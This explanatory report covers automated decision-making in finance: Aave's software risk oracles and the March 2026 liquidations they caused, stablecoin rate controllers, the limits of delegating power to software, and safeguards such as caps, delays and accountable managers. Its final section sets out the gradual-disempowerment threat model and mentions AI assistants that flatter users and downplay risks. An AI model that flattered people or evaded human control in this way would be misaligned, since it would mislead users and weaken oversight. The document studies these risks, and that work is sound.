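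The IMF's *Tokenized Finance and Money* (2026) compares the three as means of settlement. *The Rise of Tokenization* (Adrian, Cabedo and Mancini-Griffoli, 2026) compares stablecoins with tokenized deposits by how they reach users, who governs them and who absorbs losses. A stablecoin's reserves don't remove every risk. USDC, a large stablecoin, fell to about 87 cents in March 2023 because its issuer had $3.3 billion at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and recovered after the government protected the bank's depositors. An agent programmed to sell below 95 cents would have sold at a loss.

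Interest may matter more to an agent than any of this. The American stablecoin law of 2025 forbids issuers from paying it, and European law has a similar ban. So an agent told to earn as much as possible could keep the money in a savings account and buy stablecoins seconds before a payment. Davidovic and Tourpe expect agents to make money change hands faster, and this one would do so by leaving very little of it idle.

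If people did hold large sums in stablecoins, banks would keep much of the money, but on worse terms. When a customer moves $1,000 from her bank account into stablecoins, the issuer typically buys Treasury bills, and the seller deposits the $1,000 in a bank. A small insured deposit that rarely moved may now be part of an investment firm's large uninsured balance.

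## Aave, a lending market run by software

An AI agent with its own stablecoin wallet would struggle to get a bank loan, but it could borrow from Aave, which doesn't check borrowers' identities. Aave is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum and other blockchains that take deposits, lend them out, set interest rates and let traders seize the collateral behind unsafe loans, without a loan officer. The assets in these contracts grew from $5.2 billion in late 2022 to more than $26 billion, according to Chaos Labs, a company that managed Aave's risks until April 2026.

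People still govern Aave through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which holders of a token called AAVE vote on the rules and the treasury. They hire firms to do the work. Aave Labs develops the software, and Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk advised on risk.

### Deposits, loans and liquidation

Each currency has a pool. Depositors can withdraw at any time, provided that borrowers haven't taken everything. A borrower must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan, so Aave needs no credit score. The loan has no end date and can run for as long as the collateral covers it, which the contracts test with a single number:

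health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

If a borrower's health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral worth the same amount plus a bonus. Traders run programs that compete to do this. Oracles supply the prices.

According to Goverland, a site that records DAO votes, Aave's Prime market on Ethereum opened with loans of up to 80 percent of the value of a common type of collateral, liquidation once the debt exceeded 81 percent of that value, and a 6 percent bonus for liquidators. A borrower with $10,000 of collateral could therefore borrow $8,000, and liquidation would begin if the collateral's value fell below about $9,877.

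### The interest rate

The contracts set the rate from utilization (U), the share of deposits that borrowers have taken. The rate rises gently up to a target share K, called the kink, and steeply beyond it:

- up to K: rate = base + slope1 × U/K
- above K: rate = base + slope1 + slope2 × (U − K)/(1 − K)

The steep part should attract new deposits and persuade borrowers to repay before the pool runs out of funds. In early February 2026, the settings for ether, Ethereum's currency, were a base of 0, a slope1 of 2.35 percent, a kink of 92 percent and a slope2 of 8 percent, according to LlamaRisk's *Retro*. Slope2 had previously been 20 percent. In the example, a depositor withdraws 100 ether from a pool of 1,000.

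| | Deposits | Borrowed | Utilization | Rate with slope2 at 8% | Rate with slope2 at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the withdrawal | 1,000 | 864 | 86.4% | 2.21% | 2.21% |
| After the withdrawal | 900 | 864 | 96% | 6.35% | 12.35% |

Only 36 ether are left for the other depositors, so it matters how fast borrowers respond.

### Who let software change the settings

The kink, the slopes and the liquidation threshold are numbers that the contracts look up. Token holders used to change them by vote. They later let their risk managers change some of them within limits, without a vote, and then let Chaos Labs' software do the same. These programs, which Chaos Labs called risk oracles, adjusted interest rates, price caps and ceilings on deposits and loans.

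Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* proposed a common framework for the risk oracles (ARFC marks a formal proposal on Aave's forum; BGD Labs was an engineering contractor). Token holders backed it in November 2025 in a vote that drew 687,000 tokens, about 4 percent of the 16 million in existence. An update works as follows:

1. Chaos Labs' program calculates a new setting on the company's own computers and publishes it.
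2. A smart contract checks that enough time has passed since the last change.
3. Another contract checks that the change is within the permitted range.
4. An automated service applies it to Aave. No person approves it.

Token holders kept the power to reject updates or withdraw a program's permission. Two security firms had audited the framework, but LlamaRisk says no outsider could verify the program in step 1.

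### The rate dispute of February 2026

One risk oracle controlled slope2. Chaos Labs argued that the fixed curve was dangerous because one large withdrawal made the rate jump, which could drive heavily indebted borrowers to sell at the same time. Its program would start with a low slope2 and multiply it by exp(k × overshoot × time) while utilization stayed above the kink. The overshoot is how far utilization has moved from the kink toward 100 percent, and k controls how quickly slope2 grows. The longer a shortage lasted, the faster the rate would climb. The contracts allowed changes of at most 4 percentage points every eight hours. LlamaRisk's *Chaos Labs Risk Stewards* comment had suggested loosening this limit in times of stress.

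The first real shortage came in February.

| Time (UTC) | Utilization of the ether pool | Slope2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 6, 07:00 | Passes the 92% kink | 8% |
| Feb 6, 13:00 | 95.4% | Cut to 6.5% |
| Feb 7, 11:00 | Still high | Raised to 9.75% |
| Feb 7, 15:00 | 93.8%; Chaos Labs moves the kink to 94% | 9.75% |
| Feb 15, 02:00 | 99.85%, after one holder withdraws $139 million | 6.73% |
| Feb 16, 10:00 | Still above the kink | Raised to 9.15% |

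At the worst moment, borrowers paid 9.01 percent interest and depositors could withdraw only 0.15 percent of the pool. Under the old slope2 setting, the borrowing rate could have reached 22.45 percent.

LlamaRisk complained that the program had lowered slope2 during a shortage and then kept it below the published plan's 8 percent minimum for 125 hours. Chaos Labs replied that 8 percent was a starting value and that the cut was deliberate. Returns on staked ether (ether that owners lock up to help run Ethereum) were falling, and Chaos Labs feared that higher rates would set off forced sales. It also pointed out that the market recovered without losses, with borrowers repaying about 340,000 ether while depositors withdrew more than 600,000.

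The outcome doesn't show whether the low rate was better, because nobody can observe what borrowers would have done at 20 percent. LlamaRisk has the stronger case on the minimum. The plan had promised that slope2 would always stay within fixed limits, and the post that set slope2 at 8 percent called that the minimum. Chaos Labs' defense also means that it was using its own judgment inside a system token holders had approved as automatic. Chaos Labs agreed to report future changes to the program's settings, but LlamaRisk had asked for the exact values in force that February.

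The same tradeoff came up later in the year, when the pool for USDC, the dollar stablecoin, ran short of liquidity. A forum proposal, *[ARFC] Improve Liquidity Buffer for USDC on Aave v3 Ethereum Core*, called for a higher slope2, a lower kink and a pause or a firm minimum for the oracle.

### The liquidations of March 10, 2026

The next failure involved wstETH, a token that the staking service Lido gives customers in exchange for their ether. The token gains value in ether as staking rewards build up. Because wstETH and ether move together, Aave's E-Mode setting lets people borrow far more ether against wstETH than against other collateral. Many borrowers use the loan to buy more wstETH and repeat the process, which multiplies their staking income and their risk.

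Aave values wstETH at Lido's exchange rate, up to a cap called CAPO. Without it, a thief who inflated the rate could borrow against value that didn't exist. The cap is a stored past rate plus an allowance for growth since the date stored with it. In a separate vote, recorded as Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, token holders had agreed to let a risk oracle update the stored figures.

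Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains what went wrong:

1. The stored rate was 1.1572 ether, and nobody had updated it for more than a year.
2. The program calculated that it should be 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier.
3. The contract allowed an increase of only 3 percent every three days, so the stored rate rose to 1.1919.
4. No such limit applied to the stored date, which the program set to seven days earlier.
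5. Seven days of permitted growth on 1.1919 gave a cap of about 1.1939, while the true rate was roughly 1.2285.

Aave therefore valued the collateral about 2.85 percent too low. Leaving the old figures alone would have been safe, because more than a year of permitted growth, at the pace implied in step 5, had raised the old cap to about 1.26 or higher. The update erased that growth, which had added at least 0.10 ether to the cap, and raised the stored rate by only about 0.035.

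Consider a borrower with 100 wstETH and a debt of 116 ether.

| | At the true rate, 1.2285 | At the capped rate, 1.1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of collateral | 122.85 ether | 119.39 ether |
| Debt as a share of collateral | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Health factor with a 95% threshold | 1.006 | 0.978 |

Token holders had voted to raise the threshold for such loans on Ethereum from 93 to 95 percent, according to Goverland, and the Prime market opened with a threshold of 95.5 percent. Later changes may have moved these figures slightly, but at any threshold between 94.5 and 97.1 percent, the account could be liquidated at the capped rate but not at the true one.

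If liquidators repaid the whole debt, they would take 98.1 wstETH, including a 1 percent bonus. The borrower's own stake would fall from 6.85 ether to about 2.3, even though the collateral had lost no value.

Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. They gained about 499 ether, mostly from the false price. An earlier forum post, *[Risk Stewards] wstETH/wETH eMode Update*, had identified a fall in the exchange rate as the largest risk from these loans. The post referred to a fall caused by a penalty on Lido's staked ether, which would have been a real loss.

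LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes. Chaos Labs cut new borrowing of wstETH to almost nothing, and the risk managers corrected the stored rate by hand. By then the price had been wrong for more than four hours, and nobody could reverse the liquidations.

### Was it a design flaw?

Chaos Labs described the incident as a rare mismatch caused by a very old setting. In replies under its *Post-Mortem*, the company said the 3 percent limit had to suit every asset with a cap. The wstETH rate normally moves less than 0.1 percent a week, so a program that ran regularly would never need to raise the stored rate by 6.1 percent.

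But this was the first update the new program had sent, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* response. Its first task was to correct a year-old number, so the rare case was the one to test first. LlamaRisk argued that either a trial run on a copy of the blockchain or a check that the new cap was above the current rate would have caught the error. Chaos Labs promised to add the check.

The limit was meant to keep errors small, but it restricted only one of two numbers that had to change together, and even a 3 percent error was enough to liquidate borrowers with thin margins. LlamaRisk proposed asking, before approving any such program, what would happen if it sent the most extreme update its limits allow.

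Another suggestion was to pause liquidations whenever the calculated rate drops abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must sometimes sit below the reported rate to reject a false one. A pause triggered by either a false rate or a mistaken cap would protect thieves as well as borrowers. Chaos Labs said it was discussing ways to limit the damage from a wrong update without disabling the cap.

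### Who paid

Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator of the oracle, but others paid the refunds. Borrowers were owed about 513 ether, according to TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), a proposal from another of the DAO's contractors. A firm that assembles Ethereum's blocks of transactions returned about 142 ether, liquidation fees covered 13, and one liquidator gave back 42 after negotiation. That left about 317 ether for the DAO's treasury to pay, or roughly $640,000 at the price implied by LlamaRisk's estimate of the damage.

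One forum member supported the refunds but called the arrangement a moral hazard, since contractors have little reason to test carefully if the treasury always pays for their errors. He wanted Chaos Labs to repay the money, directly or out of its fees. TokenLogic's proposal did not require this.

Chaos Labs announced in early April that it was leaving. It cited the loss of other experienced contractors, the extra work on a new version of Aave, and three years of running the contract at a loss. Its budget had been $3 million. Aave Labs supported raising it to $5 million, but Chaos Labs said the minimum was $8 million. It also complained that no law settles what a risk manager owes when such a system fails, so it was exposed to unlimited possible losses in return for a small fee.

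Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder, gave a different account. According to yyctrader's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*, he said that Chaos Labs had asked to become the sole risk manager and to have its price oracles replace those of Chainlink, Aave's usual supplier, on new deployments. The farewell post claimed three years with "zero material bad debt" and didn't mention the March liquidations, as a commenter complained. The claim is consistent with those liquidations because bad debt measures what Aave loses on unpaid loans, not what it wrongly takes from borrowers.

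### After Chaos Labs

The risk oracles published nothing after April 8, but the contracts kept lending and liquidating. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs now change the settings by hand, and both must sign each change, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026). Manual changes had also required two signatures under Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, but the automated updates had bypassed that requirement.

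A forum member asked how this arrangement would handle conflicts of interest, since Aave Labs both builds the product and approves its risk settings. LlamaRisk answered that it makes the recommendations and Aave Labs reviews them for technical and security problems.

LlamaRisk plans to automate again with software that the DAO owns and that Aave Labs and other trusted partners can inspect. Its criticism of closed software is convincing, though LlamaRisk was also seeking a larger budget to replace that software. Recovery has been slow. In June, the limit on borrowing wstETH was still 1 token in both markets, and LlamaRisk proposed raising it to 7,000 and 18,000, compared with 180,000 and 70,000 earlier.

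Manual control doesn't protect against every danger. On April 18, an attacker exploited a flaw in rsETH, another project's token that Aave accepted as collateral. LlamaRisk then proposed a risk standard for all of Aave, and Kulechov said Aave would drop assets that failed it, according to The Defiant's *Aave Proposes Protocol-Wide Risk Framework After KelpDAO Exploit*.

### How much of this was machine learning

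Little of Aave's automation was clearly machine learning. Interest, health factors and liquidations are fixed arithmetic. The price cap is a short formula, and the slope2 oracle, as published, was a feedback rule with a few constants that people chose. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Interest Rate Curve Risk Oracle* came closest to learning, with a proposal to estimate from data how borrowers respond to rates and then pick the slope1 that would bring in the most revenue within set constraints. Chaos Labs wrote in its farewell post that it had built machine-learning models for Aave, but it didn't say which settings they influenced, and outsiders couldn't read the code.

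In the March failure, ordinary software correctly applied two incompatible rules, and neither account attributes the failure to a learned model. The price-cap program was at Level 3 on the five-level scale, like Robodebt.

### Dai's rates, set by vote

People, rather than software, set the interest rates for Dai, a stablecoin meant to trade at one dollar. Borrowers lock up cryptocurrency and create new Dai against it, and programs auction off this collateral if its value falls too close to the debt. That gives Dai a backing that TerraUSD lacked. As De Sclavis, Galano and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of DAI*, holders of a token called MKR voted on the fee that borrowers pay and on the savings rate that attracts people to hold Dai. If Dai trades below a dollar, a higher fee encourages borrowers to buy Dai and repay their debt, and a higher savings rate increases demand.

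MKR holders also bear losses, which gives them a reason to vote carefully. In an example by De Sclavis and colleagues, a borrower creates 100 Dai against two ether worth $150 each. If ether suddenly falls to $45, the collateral is worth $90, and no auction can recover the full debt. The system first covers the shortfall from its accumulated surplus. If that isn't enough, it creates and sells new MKR, which dilutes the holdings of the people who chose the collateral rules. Chaos Labs had no comparable stake in the settings its software changed.

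Voting is too slow for a crisis, so MKR holders can also trigger an emergency shutdown, which freezes the system and lets people exchange their Dai for collateral.

Slow votes cause trouble in ordinary times too. Token holders also set the borrowing rate for GHO, Aave's own stablecoin. *Autonomous Money Supply Strategy Utilizing Control Theory* (Boneh, 2024) reports that it took seven proposals between August 2023 and March 2024 to raise the rate from 1.5 to 7.92 percent. Other rates had risen faster, so people borrowed GHO cheaply and sold it, and at one point it traded at about 95 cents.

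Boneh proposes replacing the votes with a controller like the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. It would monitor a pool where people trade the stablecoin for other dollar coins. If the stablecoin is meant to be half the pool but makes up 70 percent, people are selling it. The error E is the excess divided by the largest possible excess, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The controller would then set the rate at 0.15 × E/(1 − E), or 10 percent.

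A second term adds up the error over time, so the rate keeps rising until the imbalance ends. With a weight of 1.5 and time measured in years, six months at 70 percent would raise E to 0.7 and the rate to 35 percent. An optional third term reacts to how quickly the error is changing.

A stablecoin's price is easier to control than inflation because the target is exact and the pool's balance is always visible. Another stablecoin, Curve's crvUSD, already sets its borrowing rate by a formula based on its price, and Boneh found that it had stayed reasonably close to a dollar, though over only about eight months.

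Boneh's simulations assume that borrowers don't react to the rate, and he withheld the controller's exact settings. He also warns that if the stablecoin has been scarce for months, the second term builds up a large negative total, which would hold the rate down just as people began to sell. He proposes limiting how far the total can fall, and somebody would have to choose that limit in advance.

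## Who sets the goals, who can intervene and who answers for errors

Whoever sets the limits on a program like Boneh's affects other people's borrowing costs without being elected. Central bankers have been in that position for decades, and economists and lawyers have a theory of when a democracy should give power to people voters can't remove. Only part of that theory applies to software, because they developed it for officials.

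### Which tasks suit officials

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares the incentives of politicians and senior officials. In its model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability, effort and luck, and the public sees only the total. A politician needs a result good enough for re-election and gains nothing from a better one. A senior official, such as a central bank governor, wants her peers and future employers to think her able, so she gains from any improvement in the result.

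Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1, effort costs half its square, and the politician's and the official's rewards are each worth 1. If candidates differ little in ability (a standard deviation of 0.5), the model gives 0.36 units of effort for the politician and 0.20 for the official. If they differ a lot (a standard deviation of 2), the politician puts in 0.18 and the official 0.80. When ability varies more, results reveal more about it, so the official works harder to look able, while the politician's re-election depends mostly on talent she can't change. Technical jobs, where ability probably varies most, therefore suit officials.

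Sharing out money is different because an incumbent can win by rewarding only a majority. Suppose a rival politician would have 90 to divide among three voters, who each expect 30 because they don't know whom he would favor. The incumbent can win two votes by giving two voters 30 each and the third nothing. This takes only 60, so she can work less and still win. Voters would do better with an official, provided somebody can instruct him to share fairly and trust him to do it. India's Finance Commission, which has no politicians, divides revenue among the states by preset criteria such as poverty. Alesina and Tabellini cite research finding its transfers fairer than those of a second commission that includes politicians. But politicians decide what to delegate, and they have little reason to give up the power to reward a majority.

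The prospect of votes or a better job does not motivate a program. Alesina and Tabellini also consider a contract that pays for measured results, which in their model always works better than leaving the job to a politician. They set it aside because many goals of public policy can't be measured well enough to enforce such a contract. A training score is a contract of this kind and, as Hadfield and Koh point out, has the same weakness.

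### Tucker's conditions

Tucker (2018), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* that expertise alone doesn't justify independence, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to elected politicians. By his argument, a program that forecast inflation better than any committee would qualify only for an advisory role on that basis. He thinks independence is justified when people want a lasting commitment, such as low inflation, that politicians will be tempted to break.

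Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Paul Tucker's seven conditions for delegating power to an independent agency, all of which must hold. The second column applies them to software.

| Tucker's condition | Can an automated system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | For settlement, yes; for interest rates, only if somebody also chooses the weights |
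| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Depends on the task |
| Politicians can't credibly commit to a settled policy | Software can help, if it is hard to change |
| The instruments work, and outside experts can judge them | Only if outsiders can inspect the system |
| The agency makes no big choices about who gains or about society's values | Rules out most decisions on taxes, benefits and rescues |
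| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy | Only with records that legislators can understand |
| Society can give officials the esteem that binds them to the goal | No |

Tucker also wants legislators and the public to understand any rule that becomes law. The Taylor rule, which fits on one line, could pass that test, but a neural network that sets the policy rate could not. He argues that a specific goal stops politicians from steering policy through appointments, and would require two separate authorities to approve each one. In the simulated Fed committee, the members' personas affected the rate more than the legal objective did, so an automated committee would need the same double approval for changes to its prompts.

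Software varies in how well it can explain its decisions. A formula's arithmetic shows how it reached its result, but a language model can write a persuasive explanation that may not describe what produced its answer. Tucker prefers committees in which each member has one vote, partly because open disagreement helps the public debate the decision. A committee made up of copies of one model would rarely produce such disagreement.

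Dismissal is the least effective way to hold an automated system accountable. An operator can replace a program in an afternoon, but the prospect of replacement does not make the program more careful. Officials do care about their reputations, and for that reason, in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker insists on an objective clear enough for the public to tell whether officials have met it. For an automated system, the threat has to fall on the people who build, buy or supervise it.

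Human accountability is often weak too. British inflation reached 11.1 percent in 2022, more than five times the target, a year after the Bank of England forecast a peak of 4 to 5 percent. Castañeda and Romero, in *Opening the Black-Box of Central Banks*, ask who took responsibility and doubt that most readers could name one member of the rate committee other than the governor. The governor does have to explain a large miss in a public letter, a modest penalty that couldn't be imposed on a program.

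### The cases compared

Tucker accepts that politicians may need to override an independent agency, but he wants the law to define that power and the public to know when politicians use it. Britain's Treasury has such a power. In extreme economic circumstances it can give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy, but its order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

Few of the automated systems have anything as clear. The table leaves out the simulated Fed committee because it makes no actual decisions. It includes the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, although people made that decision.

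| Case | Who sets the goal | Who may change the system | Who can override it, and how fast | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule for the policy rate (House bills) | Congress | The Fed | The Fed, when markets change, with a prompt explanation | The public, through inflation or lost jobs |
| ECB inflation model | EU treaty | ECB staff | Staff or the Governing Council, before each vote | The public |
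| TerraUSD | Terraform | Holders of Luna, by vote | Terra's operators, who halted it six days into the run | Mostly coin holders |
| Silicon Valley Bank rescue | Congress | Congress | Two boards and the Treasury secretary, in a weekend | Shareholders, and other banks through a levy |
| CHAPS offsetting | Bank of England | Bank of England | Nobody, once a payment has settled | The bank that sent a wrong payment, unless it gets the money back |
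| US Treasury payee checks | Congress and the president | Treasury officials | The agency that ordered the payment, after a review | The payee, through delay; the certifying officer, for a wrong payment |
| Robodebt | Cabinet | Human Services | Ministers, at any time; they took four years | Benefit recipients, then taxpayers |
| Credit scoring | Lender | Lender or its supplier | A human reviewer, after a refusal, where the law requires one | Lender, for defaults; applicant, for wrong refusals |
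| Purchase by an AI agent | Customer | Agent's developer | Customer, before payment, if she kept the right to approve the basket | Usually the shop's bank, for card fraud; customer, for the agent's mistakes |
| Aave | Token holders | Token holders; contractors, within limits | Risk managers, who needed over four hours in March 2026 | Mostly the DAO's treasury |

The people who can change a system rarely bear the consequences when it goes wrong. Lenders are a partial exception. They lose money on defaults, so they have a strong reason to predict them well, but they hardly notice the cost of refusing a good applicant.

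Being able to override a system quickly isn't enough. Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme, on any day, but the false debts counted as savings, which gave them a reason to let it continue.

### Limits and delays

One safeguard is to cap how much a system can change without a person's approval. Suppose a program sets the policy rate and can change it by at most a quarter of a point at each of the eight meetings a year. One bad inflation figure could then do little harm. But a program that is wrong about the neutral rate will err in the same direction every time, and could move the policy rate by two points in a year. A second cap, on the total change since people last checked the program, would limit this error.

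A cap slows correct moves as much as mistaken ones. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full point at once, which would have taken the capped program four meetings, or about six months. Caps can also restrict the wrong quantity, as Aave's limit on updates to its price cap did.

Another safeguard delays every change, say by a day, so that reviewers can find mistakes. Suppose that one update in 200 is wrong and costs $1 million, and that reviewers would catch 80 percent of the bad ones during the wait. The delay then saves $4,000 per update on average. But if one update in 1,000 responds to an emergency that loses $10 million a day, the delay also costs an average of $10,000 per update, so it does more harm than good even though mistakes are five times as common as emergencies.

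If the measures American officials announced on Sunday, March 12, 2023, had been subject to a 48-hour wait, they would not have taken effect by Monday's opening. The announcement alone might have calmed some depositors, but a bank short of cash on Monday morning couldn't have borrowed from the new facility.

The usual compromise lets protective changes take effect at once and delays the rest. For example, an operator could freeze new loans immediately but wait a day before raising a lending limit. This works only if everyone knows which direction of change is safe, and in Aave's interest-rate dispute the risk managers disagreed about that.

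An emergency power to skip the delay solves that problem, but whoever holds it can misuse it. Tucker would settle the procedure beforehand. An agency that reached the limit of its powers would go to elected politicians, and only they could extend those powers, by a formal and public act. That may take days, so politicians would have to approve the emergency steps in advance for a system that can fail in minutes.

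### A named person

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes firms put a named manager in charge of each important area. When a firm breaks a rule in one of these areas, the regulator can penalize the manager if it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. It found that he hadn't made sure the supplier was ready for TSB's 2018 switch to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. A manager who rents an AI model from an outside company is in much the same position, though this case involved no AI.

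The governor of Ireland's central bank said in October that clear individual roles can also help people flag problems, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026).

Nobody has said exactly what counts as reasonable steps for an AI system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard doubts that a manager could escape responsibility by pointing to the head of IT. It also notes evidence given to Parliament's Treasury Committee that fear of personal liability may be holding back adoption. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that, under examples the FCA published in October, a firm should be able to explain who oversees its models day to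 day and who is ultimately accountable.

The person accountable for a system and the person who can override it may be different people, and the accountable one may never look at a model. Holding a manager responsible for a system they can neither understand nor switch off gives the public somebody to blame but does not make the system safer. An accountability regime probably works best when the accountable person also controls the override.

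British regulators plan to stop requiring firms to certify certain staff below senior managers every year, according to Legal 500's *Financial Conduct Authority And Prudential Regulation Authority Propose Significant Streamlining* (2026). Those staff include the people who approve trading algorithms. Firms would still have to make sure their staff are competent, and senior managers would keep their personal duty of responsibility. Most of the changes depend on a bill that Parliament has not yet passed.

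### Independent review

American regulators ask banks to have their models checked by people who didn't build them. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance centers on "effective challenge", for which reviewers need enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to do so honestly and enough standing to get it changed. They examine the model's assumptions and data, usually before the bank first uses it, and later compare its output with what happened.

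Review takes time and expert staff. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before the review is finished, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Urgent needs arise mostly when conditions are unusual and models are least reliable. Suppliers may also refuse to show their code.

Banks don't have to follow the SR 26-2 guidance on model risk. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if a badly managed model makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, along with fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. So it covers a credit scorecard but not a language model that manages a bank's cash, and probably not a formula like Robodebt's. In July, a request for information on generative and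 agentic AI was still being planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### Losing the ability to take over

All four safeguards assume that somebody can judge what a system is doing and take over if necessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation undermines that ability, because it leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases and removes the routine work that used to prepare them.

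Some evidence from outside banking suggests that people can lose skills when software does part of their work. After Polish clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent, according to a 2025 study. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm that stopped using a program that had automated part of its staff's work. The staff then discovered how much they had forgotten.

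A bank could keep its cash managers in practice by having them work without the software one day a month, though it would lose some of the savings. BIS describes a cheaper method that some central banks use for checking data. A model flags suspicious entries, experts review them, and the model learns from their corrections. This keeps the experts in practice, but only on the cases the model picks.

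Even with practice, there wouldn't be enough people. If staff needed five minutes to approve each of the 212,000 payments that CHAPS handles in a day, the work would require about 2,200 people working a full eight-hour day. The number would be far higher in an economy where AI agents trade with one another all night. People could handle the largest and most urgent payments, but other software would have to be the fallback for the rest.

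### Many institutions, few models

That other software helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten banks uses a model that goes badly wrong on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, five or more of the models fail on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten banks rent the same model, and its failures affect every user, all ten are affected together on one day in a hundred. Each bank's own review would find the same 1 percent risk in both cases.

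Under the American guidance, each bank should consider what could make several of its models fail together, such as shared data. Only an authority with information on all the banks can do this for the whole system. OpenAI's large share in the Cambridge survey suggests that this system-wide risk is already a practical concern.

British law lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers as critical, which brings them under the financial regulators. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of 2026. The committee couldn't see why the Treasury had been slow to use a power more than a year old, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. It also asked for stress tests of how AI could worsen a market shock. The FCA expects firms to keep fallback options and to know when they rely on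 a single model, The Paypers reports. It also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses, which could reveal the same fault in several places.

A second supplier costs money, and two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Regulators could test for this by giving both models the same difficult cases and counting how often both get the same case wrong.

### Institutions that no longer need people

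Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe a danger that remains even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

1. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation.
2. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use it, and those that hold back lose ground.
3. Institutions then lose little by neglecting people, who can no longer bargain by withholding their work.
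4. The losses reinforce one another. States with less reason to represent their citizens would also have AI that can shape what citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organize.

Even if each AI system did what its designer intended, people could still lose influence, because competition between institutions pushes those institutions to automate. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become global and permanent, and could even end in human extinction, since people need substantial resources to live well.

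Taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the government has a strong interest in people having jobs. If a handful of AI companies paid most taxes instead, the Treasury would have more reason to listen to those companies.

The fullest reply is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It argues that people would lose their wages but still receive the income from AI's work, because they would own the capital, and that governments could tax any wages AI systems earned. Its guess is that the risk of a few people ending up with most of the power is about ten times as high as the risk of everyone losing power to AI that developers had successfully aligned.

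The argument about ownership is good news mainly for people who own capital. Most people have little and would depend on taxes and transfers. But taxing AI on their behalf requires a state that still serves them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will keep doing so.

The notes also argue that truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of a few countries and companies that they were losing power, and that these leaders could agree to stop it. Handing decisions to trustworthy AI might even give people more control over what happens, because the AI would pursue their aims more competently. But the notes describe another world, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, in which customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. The notes call this version more convincing than expected.

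A slow change also gives people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out opposition, conflict and changes of mind. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to provoke upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. That makes people less likely to lose power gradually and without disruption, but upheaval is also dangerous.

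Robodebt is evidence for both sides. People resisted and won, but it took years. The resistance came from recipients, journalists, tribunal members, lawyers and judges. Software could take over much of the work of every group except the recipients, who had complained from the beginning without stopping anything.
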